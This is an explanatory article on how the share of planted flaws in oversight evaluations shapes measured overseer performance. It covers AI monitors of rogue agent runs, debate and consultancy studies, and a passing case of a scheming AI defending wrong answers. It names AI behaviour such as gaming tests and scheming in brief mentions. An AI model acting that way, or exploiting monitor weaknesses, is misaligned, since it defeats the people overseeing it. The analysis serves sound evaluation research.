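# Choosing the base rate of planted flaws in oversight evaluations

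## What is the base rate of planted flaws, and why must someone choose it?

An oversight evaluation measures how well a reviewer catches mistakes in finished work, usually the work of an AI system. The reviewer, called the *overseer*, is a person or an AI system that judges whether each task in a set is flawed. The tasks might be code changes, legal answers, or logs of what a software agent did. The experimenter deliberately puts an error, called a *planted flaw*, in some of the tasks. The *base rate*, or prevalence (π), is the fraction of tasks that contain a flaw. If 20 of 200 tasks are flawed, the base rate is 10%.

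Much AI regulation and safety practice relies on overseers. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as people deliberately monitoring a system's operation and output, and intervening when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. They treat monitoring as signal detection, in which the overseer gathers cues until the evidence of a problem is strong enough to act on. Organisations also use AI models as overseers because, as Chen, Zheng and colleagues note in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), generative systems produce work far faster than people can check it. In the simplest evaluations, the overseer makes one decision per task, either flagging the work as flawed or accepting it.

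### Why experimenters plant the flaws

To score an overseer's verdict, the experimenter must know the right one, which takes a lot of work to establish for ordinary AI output. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) assembled five datasets of correct and flawed solutions for *FindTheFlaws*, in fields from medicine to coding, and they point out that experts need a lot of time to label errors in long reasoning accurately. An experimenter who plants flaws instead starts with something correct and adds an error in a known place, and so knows the right verdict before any overseer sees the task.

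Natural errors can also be too rare to study. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had an AI reviewer check short financial briefs drafted by another AI model. Lijo planned to compare planted errors with natural ones, but the drafting model made no natural errors in 140 briefs. Rogue behaviour by software agents is even harder to collect. In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) explain that genuine cases are too few for statistics, that companies cannot release their logs, and that deliberately running malicious agents raises ethical problems. They instead had AI models write rogue runs from a catalogue of 127 incident patterns.

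Planted flaws are an imperfect substitute for natural ones because they may be easier to spot. In Lijo's briefs, the reviewer was especially good at catching a figure that belonged to another company, a flaw that made the same number appear twice in the draft.

An evaluation needs clean tasks as well as flawed ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through leading AI models and two commercial review tools. The best single system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. But all ten papers had errors, and Litvak did not count false positives, so the best system may have been better at detecting errors or may simply have raised more objections. Clean tasks would distinguish these explanations. Someone then has to decide how many tasks of each kind to include, because a planted sample, unlike a natural sample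 of work, has no error rate until the experimenter sets one.

### Four outcomes on 200 tasks

Take an overseer who reviews 200 code changes, 20 of which contain a planted bug. The overseer flags 34 of them.

| | Overseer flags | Overseer accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flawed** | 16 hits | 4 misses | 20 |
| **Clean** | 18 false alarms | 162 correct acceptances | 180 |
| **Total** | 34 | 166 | 200 |

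*Recall* (r) is the share of flawed tasks that the overseer flags, here 16 out of 20, or 80%. The miss rate is one minus recall, here 20%. The *false-alarm rate* (f) is the share of clean tasks that the overseer wrongly flags, here 18 out of 180, or 10%. *Precision* is the share of flagged tasks that are flawed, here 16 out of 34, or 47%. Recall and the false-alarm rate each use one row of the table, but precision uses both rows, so it changes with the base rate even when the overseer's behaviour does not.

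Two further quantities separate skill from strictness. *Discriminability* (d′) is how well the overseer can tell flawed work from clean work, whatever the readiness to flag. The *criterion* (c) is how much evidence of a flaw the overseer requires before flagging. In the standard model both follow from recall and the false-alarm rate:

d′ = z(r) − z(f)

c = −½ [z(r) + z(f)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. For the overseer in the table, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28, which gives d′ = 2.12 and c = 0.22. If the same person becomes more suspicious and flags 18 of the 20 flawed changes and 36 of the 180 clean ones, recall rises to 90% and the false-alarm rate to 20%. Discriminability (d′) is still 2.12 but the criterion (c) drops to −0.22, because the overseer flags more readily but is no better at telling flawed changes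 from clean ones.

The most lenient form of oversight is *deference*, accepting the AI's output without judging it. An overseer who defers on every task has a recall and a false-alarm rate of zero.

Studies can define hits and false alarms differently, which matters when comparing their results. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a "hit" is the acceptance of correct AI advice and a "false alarm" is the acceptance of incorrect advice. Under that convention, the first overseer above has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. The change of convention reverses the sign of the criterion but leaves discriminability unchanged.

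### Test rate, deployment rate, believed rate

"The base rate" can refer to three numbers. The *test rate* is the base rate in the experiment, the *deployment rate* is the base rate in real use, and the *believed rate* is what the overseer believes the base rate to be.

The experimenter sets the test rate. The deployment rate depends on which AI model does the work and how hard the tasks are, and it can change with every new version of the model. Often nobody has measured it, and even a record with no errors only gives an upper limit. If Lijo's 140 clean briefs count as independent checks, they show with 95% confidence only that the drafter errs less than 2.1% of the time. This uncertainty matters to anyone who uses test results to set an *audit budget* (b), the fraction of tasks that can get a full check, because that decision depends on how often flaws occur in real use, not on how many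 the experimenter planted.

Overseers form their belief about the rate from what they are told and what they experience. Chen and colleagues made half of the recommendations in their test wrong, and told their AI overseers only that the assistant was "sometimes wrong". In one condition, Lijo deliberately understated the rate in the reviewer's prompt, giving it as 3% when 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure.

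The examples people see can mislead them about the base rate, even if nobody tells them anything false. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on a platform where people label medical images, in this case white blood cells that may be cancerous. The platform mixes images that need a label with images that have a known answer, and gives feedback on those with a known answer. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the images that needed labels for every labeller. Among the feedback images, the experimenters set the share at 20% for some labellers and 50% for others. Labellers do not see these settings, so those in the 50% group had good reason to believe the rate was well above its true value.

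Even the test rate can be hard to state as one number. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to rate videos with the help of an AI judge, and secretly altered 34 of the judge's 120 scores, or 28%. They later discarded eight of the alterations as invalid, for instance because the experts disagreed on the right score. Six of the unaltered scores also turned out to be badly wrong, so the raters saw between 32 and 40 bad scores. The published analysis compares 26 planted errors with 80 sound scores, a rate of just under 25%.

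### Why no rate is neutral

With a fixed number of tasks, every flawed task takes the place of a clean one. Suppose the experimenter has 200 tasks and the overseer's true recall is 80%. At a test rate of 50%, there are 100 flawed tasks, and the estimate of recall has a standard error of 4 percentage points. At 10%, there are 20 flawed tasks, and the standard error is about 9 points. At 1%, there are two flawed tasks, so measured recall can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

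More tasks would solve this, but the test would take reviewers much longer. In *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on how people judge answers from an AI model, participants researched each answer online for about 20 minutes. At that pace, a test with 100 flaws would take 67 hours at a 50% base rate, but more than 3,300 hours at a 1% base rate, because it would need 10,000 tasks. Lijo's experiment spread only 120 reviews over several error rates, so it had no flawed drafts at the 2% level and only one at the 5% level. It therefore provides almost no evidence about missed errors at those rates.

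The obvious remedy is *enrichment*, which means giving the test a higher share of flawed tasks than real use has. This gives precise estimates of how the overseer behaves, but in an unusual setting. Someone who finds a bug in every second code change may read the next one differently from someone who hasn't seen a bug all week. Research on human search supports this concern, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the *low-prevalence effect*. Using equal numbers of flawed and clean tasks is fair only in the sense that the experimenter learns about as much about recall as about false alarms, and the overseer still sees an AI that is wrong half the time.

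### Rates in use

Recent studies have used very different rates. In *Looks Fine to Me*, which has the highest rate here, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 participants six Python tasks each and a coding agent to complete them. The agent gave each participant two correct solutions, two that failed the automatic checks, and two that passed the checks but had a silent defect.

| Study | Work under review | Test rate | Reason for the rate |
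|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Code from an AI agent | 67% (33% silent, 33% visible) | Comparable exposure to each kind of output |
| Chen and colleagues | Recommendations from an AI assistant | 50% | None |
| Dong and colleagues | AI scores for teaching videos | 28% | None beyond a cap of three altered scores per video |
| Recchia and colleagues, *Confirmation Bias* | Answers from GPT-4 | 25% | The model's own error rate on the questions |
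| Felicia and colleagues | Runs of coding agents | 8.1% | Realism |

Some of these rates are by-products of the design. Chen and colleagues show each of their 19 items in a correct and a flawed version, which makes the rate 50%. The 67% in the coding study depends on counting the two solutions that visibly fail the checks. Of the four solutions that pass, two are defective, so a participant deciding whether to trust a passing solution faces a base rate of 50%.

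The 25% in *Confirmation Bias* is the only rate in the table that nobody planted. GPT-4 got 12 of the 48 questions wrong, and participants were told that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Recchia and colleagues wanted overseers to know that the system is usually right, which would not be true in a test with half the answers wrong. Still, 25% is the error rate of one model on one set of specialist questions about law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language, and a stronger model would have had a lower rate.

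Felicia and colleagues give the longest argument for their rate. Their large test set has 639 rogue runs among 7,935, or 8.1%. They call this rate realistic and deliberately conservative because published failure rates are higher, such as 23.9% in the benchmark ToolEmu and 62.5% to 82.2% in AgentHarm. The comparison is weak support because both benchmarks are designed to expose unsafe behaviour, so a rate below theirs could still be far above the rate in ordinary use. Calling 8.1%, about one run in twelve, realistic is also hard to reconcile with their remark that genuine rogue events are too rare for statistical evaluation.

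Their main scores come from a separate set of 216 runs, half of them rogue, rather than from the 8.1% set. They measured recall and false alarms on those runs, then used the results to calculate what precision would be at a base rate of 8.1%. This calculation, called *reweighting*, holds recall and the false-alarm rate from an enriched test fixed and changes only π.

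## How does the base rate change the scores of an overseer whose behaviour stays the same?

The example in this section is an overseer who flags 80% of flawed tasks and 5% of clean ones, whatever the base rate. Real overseers often flag differently when flaws are rare, but holding recall and the false-alarm rate fixed shows how much the base rate alone can change a score.

### Precision

Out of N tasks, πN are flawed, and the overseer flags rπN of them. The other (1 − π)N are clean, and the overseer flags f(1 − π)N of those. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives precision:

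Precision = rπ / [rπ + f(1 − π)]

For 10,000 tasks, with r = 0.80 and f = 0.05, this gives:

| Base rate | Hits | False alarms | Precision | Flawed share of accepted work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 250 | 94% | 17% |
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% | 2.3% |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 8 | about 500 | 1.6% | 0.02% |

From the top row to the bottom, hits fall by a factor of 500 while false alarms only double. At a base rate of 0.1%, someone who follows up every flag checks about 63 cases for each flaw found. The share of accepted work that contains flaws also falls, mostly because there are fewer flaws to miss.

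The formula is easier to use in odds. The odds that a flag is correct equal the odds that a task is flawed, π/(1 − π), multiplied by r/f. For this overseer r/f is 16, so at a base rate of 1% the odds that a task is flawed are 1:99 and the odds that a flag is correct are 16:99, a precision of 14%. Reducing this overseer's false alarms can raise precision more than improving its recall can. At the same base rate, perfect recall would raise r/f to 20 and precision to 17%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise r/f to 80 and precision to 45%.

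People who ignore the base rate and read high recall as a sign that flags are reliable commit the *base-rate fallacy*. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI monitors that must predict misconduct from an agent's early steps, illustrates it with 100 user queries, eight of them malicious. A detector that correctly classifies 90% of the malicious queries and 90% of the harmless ones flags about seven malicious queries and nine harmless ones, so only 44% of its flags are correct.

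### Accuracy

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right:

Accuracy = πr + (1 − π)(1 − f)

Accuracy changes linearly with π, from 1 − f when no task is flawed to r when every task is. For the overseer above, lowering the base rate raises accuracy from 87.5% at a base rate of 50% to 93.5% at 10% and 94.9% at 1%, even though precision falls sharply.

An overseer who defers on every task has an accuracy of 1 − π, which is 99% at a base rate of 1%. Deferring is more accurate than reviewing once π drops below f/(r + f), here 5.9%. The reviewer's precision falls below 50% at the same point, because each hit adds one right verdict compared with deferring and each false alarm removes one. This is a good reason to distrust accuracy when flaws are rare, since at a base rate of 1% the reviewer still catches 80 of every 100 flaws while the deferring overseer catches none.

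The slope of the line is r − (1 − f), so accuracy rises with the base rate when r is greater than 1 − f. The code reviewer from the earlier example has 80% recall and 10% false alarms in the normal mood, and 90% and 20% in the more suspicious one. At a base rate of 50%, its accuracy is 85% in both moods. At 10%, its accuracy is 89% in the normal mood and 81% in the suspicious one, a difference that a designer who tested only at 50% would miss.

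### The same line in lie detection

Researchers who study lie detection have argued about this line for more than two decades. Their experiments ask people to judge whether a speaker is honest, so a lie corresponds to a flaw. Timothy Levine's *Deception and Deception Detection* describes people as truth-biased, meaning that they judge more than half of all messages to be honest and so do better on truths than on lies. In 2001 Hee Sun Park and Levine proposed what became the Park–Levine model, in which overall accuracy equals accuracy on truths times the share of truths, plus accuracy on lies times the share of lies. This is equivalent to the accuracy formula above, and for truth-biased judges it predicts that overall accuracy rises as lies become rarer.

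Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled results from 24,483 judges and found that they classified 54% of messages correctly. The judges recognised 47% of lies and 61% of truths. The 54% is the average of these two rates, so it applies when truths and lies are evenly split, as they are in most of these experiments; *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) calls the even split "ubiquitous". If one message in ten were a lie, the same judges would score about 60% while still recognising only 47% of lies.

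Within a single experiment the formula is always correct, because it only adds up the correct verdicts on lies and on truths. But the accuracy on each might change when the mix of lies and truths changes. Levine cites a formal test of the model from 2006, with Kim, Park and Hughes, which found that accuracy is a predictable linear function of the base rate. *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, Clare and colleagues, 2014) then tested the model in live conversation, in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 participants. Accuracy rose linearly with the share of honest messages in all three, with an average correlation of .61. It made no difference whether the judges took part in the conversation or only watched, or whether they already knew the speaker.

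Burgoon (2015), in *Rejoinder to Levine, Clare et al.'s Comparison of the Park-Levine Probability Model*, objected that the experiments rested on a faulty idea of interactive deception and did not validly test the rival account, interpersonal deception theory, which holds that people in a conversation do respond to whether the other person is lying. Burgoon also called the Park-Levine model a description rather than an explanation. Park and Levine (2015) replied in *Base Rates, Deception Detection, and Deception Theory*, using Burgoon's own interactive data to argue that people are insensitive to deception with or without interaction.

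Someone designing an oversight evaluation doesn't need to settle much of this dispute. Burgoon is right that the model doesn't explain why judges believe speakers, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on the reason. If conversation made people better at spotting lies, the line's height and slope would change, but it would still be straight. It bends only if judges' recall or false-alarm rate changes with the base rate. The experiments show no sign of a large change of that kind, although a correlation of .61 leaves more than 60% of the variation in accuracy unexplained.

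The accuracy of an AI judge also has to be interpreted in light of the base rate. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, Markowitz and Levine (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older model, judge human honesty in 12 studies. According to Michigan State University (2025), the studies involved over 19,000 simulated participants. The model did best on statements about feelings towards friends, with an accuracy of 57.7%. Always answering "honest" would be 50% accurate if half of the statements were lies, but 60% accurate if only 40% were.

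### Which measures depend on the base rate

For the overseer with 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, the common measures come out as follows:

| Measure | π = 50% | π = 10% | π = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 94% | 64% | 14% |
| F1 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| Accuracy | 87.5% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| Recall | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Balanced accuracy | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
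| Discriminability (d′) | 2.49 | 2.49 | 2.49 |

*F1*, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, depends on π because precision does. It equals 2rπ / [rπ + f(1 − π) + π]. An overseer who flags everything gets an F1 of 2π/(1 + π), which is 0.67 in a balanced test and 0.02 at a base rate of 1%. A high F1 in a balanced test can therefore be misleading. *PreAct-Bench* scores monitors on equal numbers of ethical and unethical plans. The small model Gemma3-4B flagged nearly every plan in four of its five subject areas and averaged an F1 of 0.667, while GPT-4o, which was much better at telling the two kinds of plan apart, averaged 0.613.

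*Balanced accuracy* is the average of recall and 1 − f, which equals ordinary accuracy at a base rate of 50%.

Two further measures need graded suspicion scores rather than yes-or-no verdicts, because they trace performance as the criterion moves from strict to lenient. The *ROC curve* plots recall against the false-alarm rate. The area under it is the probability that the overseer finds a random flawed task more suspicious than a random clean one, so it does not depend on π, and a useless overseer gets 0.5 at any base rate. The *precision–recall curve* plots precision against recall. The area under it depends on π and is roughly π for a useless overseer, so an area of 0.30 would be poor in a balanced test but impressive at a base rate of 1%.

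Recall and the false-alarm rate are independent of π only in the sense that each is calculated from one kind of task, either flawed or unflawed. Felicia and colleagues varied the share of rogue runs in their test from 2% to 20% and found identical false-alarm rates throughout, which they describe as true "by definition". They had subsampled the test set, and the share of rogue runs can't affect a monitor that judges each run separately. The check confirms the arithmetic but can't show whether an overseer who sees the whole stream would behave the same way as the share changed.

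Measures that leave out π don't show how many flags people would have to review or what share of them would be correct. A second overseer who catches 99% of flaws and flags 24% of clean tasks would have a balanced accuracy of 87.5%, the same as the overseer in the table. But at a base rate of 1%, the second overseer would raise 2,475 flags per 10,000 tasks, of which only 4% would be correct, while the first would raise 575.

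Discriminability and the area under the ROC curve also leave out the criterion, so they describe what an overseer could achieve at some setting, not what it does. Most of the ROC curve may lie at settings nobody could use. If one task in 1,000 is flawed and recall is 80%, at least half of the flags can be correct only if the false-alarm rate stays below about 0.08%. That range is less than a thousandth of the curve's horizontal axis, so an overseer can have an excellent total area and still perform badly within that range.

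The practical remedy is to publish r, f and π together. Anyone can then compute the other single-verdict measures at any base rate. A paper that gives precision, recall and the base rate also allows readers to recover the false-alarm rate:

f = rπ(1 − P) / [P(1 − π)], where P is precision

Accuracy and π alone do not suffice, because many combinations of recall and false alarms produce the same accuracy.

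### Published results at other base rates

Dong and colleagues asked teaching experts to rate how much they agreed with each score from an AI judge, and counted a rating of 1 or 2 out of 5 as flagging an error. The experts flagged 44% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the sound scores. At the test's base rate of just under 25%, 59% of their flags were correct. If they behaved the same way at a base rate of 10%, 33% of their flags would be correct. Below a base rate of 18.5%, accepting every AI score would be more accurate than following the experts.

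The area under the ROC curve for the same ratings is 0.77, which does not show that the experts missed more than half of the errors. They could tell good scores from bad ones moderately well but needed a lot of evidence before disagreeing, with a criterion (c) of about 0.7. Their recall also depended on the kind of error. They caught 51% of scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh, and they caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. A different mix of planted errors would therefore have changed their overall recall at the same base rate.

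AI monitors often have much higher recall, which makes their false alarms easy to overlook. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 1,505 cases of misbehaviour, such as insecure code or gaming a test, each paired with a benign response to the same request. It reports miss rates and false-alarm rates, so its results are easy to convert to other base rates. The next table adds some of its figures to those from the teaching experts, *PreAct-Bench* and the rogue-agent monitors that Felicia and colleagues tested.

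| Overseer | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision at 50% | Precision at 8% | Precision at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching experts | 44% | 10% | 81% | 28% | 4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, rogue agents | 95.4% | 5.6% | 94% | 60% | 15% |
| 847 pattern rules, rogue agents | 86.1% | 77.8% | 53% | 9% | 1% |
| Gemma3-27B, early steps | 86.1% | about 14% | 86% | 35% | 6% |
| GPT-5.4, early steps | 69.2% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
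| Gemini 2.5 Flash, misbehaviour | 85% | 36% | 70% | 17% | 2% |

The pattern rules have respectable recall only because they flag nearly everything. Flagging at random gives a precision equal to the base rate, and at 8% the rules do barely better.

The choice of base rate can also reverse a ranking. In *PreAct-Bench*'s balanced test, Gemma3-27B has an F1 of 0.84 and GPT-5.4 has 0.82. At a base rate of 8%, Gemma3-27B's F1 drops to about 0.50, while GPT-5.4's stays at 0.82 because GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms. But if GPT-5.4's true false-alarm rate were 0.5% rather than zero, its precision would fall from 100% to 92% at a base rate of 8%, and to 12% at 0.1%.

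Felicia and colleagues report a similar pair of overseers. On their balanced set, GPT-4.1-mini has a higher F1 than o4-mini, 0.95 to 0.93. At a base rate of 8%, o4-mini scores higher, 0.89 to 0.73. That reversal rests on very little data, since on 108 clean runs o4-mini raised one false alarm and GPT-4.1-mini raised six.

A prompt change that looks sensible in a balanced test can look like a mistake when flaws are rarer. When Yang and colleagues required monitors to quote evidence for their verdicts, Gemini 2.5 Flash's miss rate fell from 15% to 7%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 36% to 58%. In 1,000 cases, that would produce 40 more catches and 110 more false alarms at a base rate of 50%, but about six more catches and 202 more false alarms at 8%.

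The 8% figure is somewhat doubtful because *PreAct-Bench* takes it from the share of malicious queries that users send to chatbots, which the paper acknowledges is only a stand-in for how often models misbehave. The paper's conclusion depends on this figure. It calls a monitor informative if the monitor misses at most 25% of unethical plans and at least 70% of its flags are correct. No model passes at 8%, but Gemma3-27B fails only on precision and would pass if about 28% or more of the plans were unethical.

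The false-alarm rate in the formula is uncertain too, because it depends on which clean tasks the overseer sees. Felicia and colleagues measured GPT-4.1-mini's 5.6% rate on clean runs that share their tasks with rogue runs, but 91% of the clean runs in their set with an 8.1% base rate are ordinary runs generated independently. On another set of matched pairs, the same monitor flagged 36.4% of clean runs and caught only 62% of rogue ones. Felicia and colleagues attribute the higher false-alarm rate to clean runs that were artificially hard for this monitor, and trust the lower rate. With the results from the harder set, precision at a base rate of 8.1% would be 13% instead of 60%.

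## What is gained and what is hidden when half the cases are wrong?

A base rate of 50% is standard in much of the research on *scalable oversight*, which looks for ways that people or weaker AI models can supervise more capable AI systems. The best-known proposal is *debate*, in which two copies of an AI argue for opposite answers to a question and a judge picks one. To find out whether debate helps, researchers usually compare it with *consultancy*, in which a single AI, the consultant, argues for one answer and the judge may question it before deciding whether to believe it. The judge is the overseer. A consultancy case is flawed when the consultant defends the wrong answer, and the judge flags a case by rejecting the consultant's answer.

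### Why the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time

In *assigned consultancy*, the usual form, the experimenters tell the consultant which answer to defend, and half the time they choose the wrong one. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran every question twice, once for each answer, so exactly half of the assigned answers were wrong.

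Julian Michael, who helped introduce consultancy as a baseline, explained in a comment on Fabien Roger's 2024 post *Open consultancy* why consultants should be wrong half the time. If a consultant is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by always agreeing with it, without supervising it. A judge of debates has no such shortcut, so the two scores would not be comparable. With an even split, always agreeing scores 50%, the same as guessing, and anything above 50% must come from telling good arguments from bad ones. The even split also gives the experimenter as much data on wrong answers as on right ones.

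Debate has a large advantage under this design. Quanta Magazine reports that in an early 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues, AI judges were right 76% of the time after debates between persuasive models and 54% of the time without debate. In the 2024 talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael noted a problem with that comparison: the AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Together, the 54% and 90% figures imply that the judge accepted roughly 94% of correct arguments and 86% of incorrect ones. A judge that credulous will always score close to 50% when half the arguments are wrong.

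### When the AI picks its own answer

Roger proposed *open consultancy*, in which the AI chooses which answer to defend. In Roger's version, the judge's opinion is used only to train the AI to be convincing, and the AI's choice is the final answer. The idea is that if true claims are easier to defend than false ones, an AI trained to convince the judge will choose the truth. One commenter objected that a judge without expertise may find an argument that √3 is rational as plausible as one that it is irrational. Roger accepts that a scheming AI could then give the wrong answer every time, whereas an assigned consultant would be wrong only half the time, but adds that nobody should consult an AI on a question where the judge can't tell good arguments from bad.

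Kenton and colleagues tested a version that keeps the judge's verdict as the final answer. They used AI models as judges on nine sets of questions, with Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, as the consultant and the debaters. To simulate an open consultant, they kept only the consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the one the model itself would have given. They treated the debates in a similar way, labelling the debater who defended the model's own answer as the protagonist. The result of the comparison changed:

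| | Assigned answers | AI's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong answers | 50% | 12% (reading), 16% (text only), 29% (images) |
| Score for always agreeing | 50% | 88%, 84%, 71% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | Higher with debate on all tasks | Higher with consultancy on reading; elsewhere equal for the strongest judge, higher with consultancy for weaker ones |
| Judge's accuracy when the AI is wrong | Not the main comparison | Much higher with debate |

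Most of this reversal can occur without any change in the judge's skill. In the Khan experiment, which also used reading questions, the credulous judge accepted 94% of correct arguments and 86% of incorrect ones. If those rates held and the consultant were right 88% of the time, the judge's accuracy would rise from 54% to 84%, above the 76% for debate. There is no reason for the debate score to rise in the same way, because the judge sees both answers defended whichever one the AI prefers. The calculation is rough, since Michael's 90% was a spoken estimate, but it shows how a judge who catches only one wrong answer in seven can appear to outperform debate.

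The open design also changes which answers are wrong. Kenton and colleagues found that judges did worse against wrong answers the consultant would have chosen itself than against wrong answers it was assigned. Their explanation is that a strong model's own mistakes fall on harder questions, while assigned mistakes fall on easy and hard questions alike. If so, reweighting the results of assigned consultancy to a base rate of 12% would overestimate the judge's performance, because recall would drop along with the base rate.

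### When judging beats deference

The accuracy formula already gives the base rate below which deference beats judging, f / (r + f). With two possible answers, a judge who rejects the AI's answer chooses the other one, so each correct rejection repairs a wrong answer and each false alarm spoils a right one. Judging therefore pays only if it repairs more answers than it spoils:

πr > (1 − π)f

A judge who rejects 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones breaks even at 0.2 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 25%. Below that rate, the judge's interventions do more harm than good:

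| Share of wrong answers | Accuracy of deference | Accuracy of judging | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 70% | +20 points |
| 25% | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 12% | 88% | 78% | −10 points |
| 5% | 95% | 79% | −16 points |

On a balanced test, this judge would show a gain of 20 points, but it would make a 95% accurate AI considerably worse. To help such an AI while still catching 60% of its mistakes, the judge would have to reject fewer than about 3% of the AI's correct answers.

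The break-even rate matters most when the judge's verdict is final. If a flag only sends the case to someone else for a closer look, a false alarm leads to an extra check rather than a wrong answer, and a judge can be useful far below this rate.

### Judging a model that is right 75% of the time

*Confirmation Bias*, the study by Recchia and colleagues in which the 25% error rate came from GPT-4's own mistakes, compares human judgment with simply deferring to GPT-4. The 106 participants were UK-based freelancers who each answered 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. They gave probabilities for the two answers before reading GPT-4's answer, after reading it, and again after researching the question online without AI tools. All participants knew that GPT-4 was usually right, and half also received six AI-written suggestions on what to look up.

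Final accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Someone who did no research and agreed with GPT-4 on every question would have scored 75%. Each participant did about 16 hours of research, at 20 minutes a question, and ended up no more accurate than that. On the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged only 39% of the suggestions likely to point a layperson towards the right answer.

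Participants also became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. The same happened in a second wave, when Recchia and colleagues paid a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Confidence rose less when GPT-4 was wrong than when it was right, so participants took some account of the evidence. But many treated a failure to find a contradiction as support for the answer. One, reasoning that the AI was usually right, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

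The rise in confidence is a bad sign. Evidence should on average favour the truth, so good research should lower people's average confidence in wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, people's tendency to favour information that fits their existing beliefs. That is plausible, but the questions that misled GPT-4 may also be ones where the easiest sources to find mislead people. With only 12 wrong answers, this is hard to rule out.

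A separate group of ten people did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers. They averaged 73%, about the same as the participants who saw them. Their scores varied much more, from 50% to 90%, and the best two beat all 106 participants in the main study. Ten people are too few for firm conclusions, but one would expect this pattern if seeing a usually correct answer moves both strong and weak researchers towards the AI's own score.

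### The preliminary study and the earlier success

In a preliminary study, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people answer four questions each after chatting with GPT-3.5. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's initial answer was right on exactly three of the four. Half of the participants first read AI-written arguments for both answers, a kind of one-round debate. Without these arguments, accuracy was 69%, significantly below the model's 75%. With them, it was 73%, not significantly different from the model's.

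The published numbers also allow a rough estimate of recall and false alarms. Each participant faced one question on which the model's initial answer was wrong, and 72 of the 192 got it right, so recall was 37.5%. Overall accuracy was 71%, which implies that participants rejected about 18% of the model's correct answers. Their break-even rate was therefore about 32%, higher than the model's actual error rate of 25%. In a balanced test, the same behaviour would have produced 60% accuracy, ten points better than deference, and human oversight would have appeared to help.

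Even the 37.5% is generous, because in 20 of the 72 cases GPT-3.5 switched to supporting the right answer during the chat. Recchia and colleagues credit 40 cases to participants who got the model to contradict itself or worked out the answer from its responses.

The arguments for both sides helped on the questions where the model was wrong, though this finding was exploratory. Those questions were only a quarter of the total, and overall accuracy did not improve significantly. The group without the arguments had better-calibrated final probabilities. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to its members deferring confidently to a model that was usually right. A test with more wrong answers from the model would have given more weight to the benefit of the arguments and less to that of deference.

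These results conflict with an influential 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, which found that people chatting with an AI model outperformed both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and suggest that participants may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. On a test of factual knowledge, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before an incorrect one, and they did best when they sent none. The number of messages made no difference on questions about a long story that nobody had time to read, where prior knowledge didn't help.

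This evidence is indirect, because people probably chat longer about questions they find hard, and would get more of those wrong whatever their strategy. But the strategy would explain the gain even if nobody spotted a bad argument. A person who knows facts the model lacks can raise the joint score this way, but the advantage shrinks as the model learns those facts.

### Scoring truth against falsehood

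When the AI is usually right, a judge can achieve high accuracy by deferring to it. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) illustrate this in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* with an imaginary method, OpenTrust, in which the AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer more than 90% of the time on a sample of school maths problems, so OpenTrust would beat any real method that relied on a weak judge, even though it involves no oversight. They also consider assigned consultancy too weak a baseline, because a judge who always hears both sides should obviously do better than one who hears only the wrong side half the time.

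They propose to measure how much a method favours an AI that tells the truth over one that doesn't. The experimenter runs each question twice, with the AI arguing for the true answer in one run and for the false answer in the other. The *agent score difference* (ASD) is

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

where p(true) is the probability the judge gives the true answer after hearing the AI argue for it, and p(false) is the probability the judge gives the false answer after hearing the AI argue for that. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the ASD is about 0.29. OpenTrust scores zero, because its judge believes true and false answers equally.

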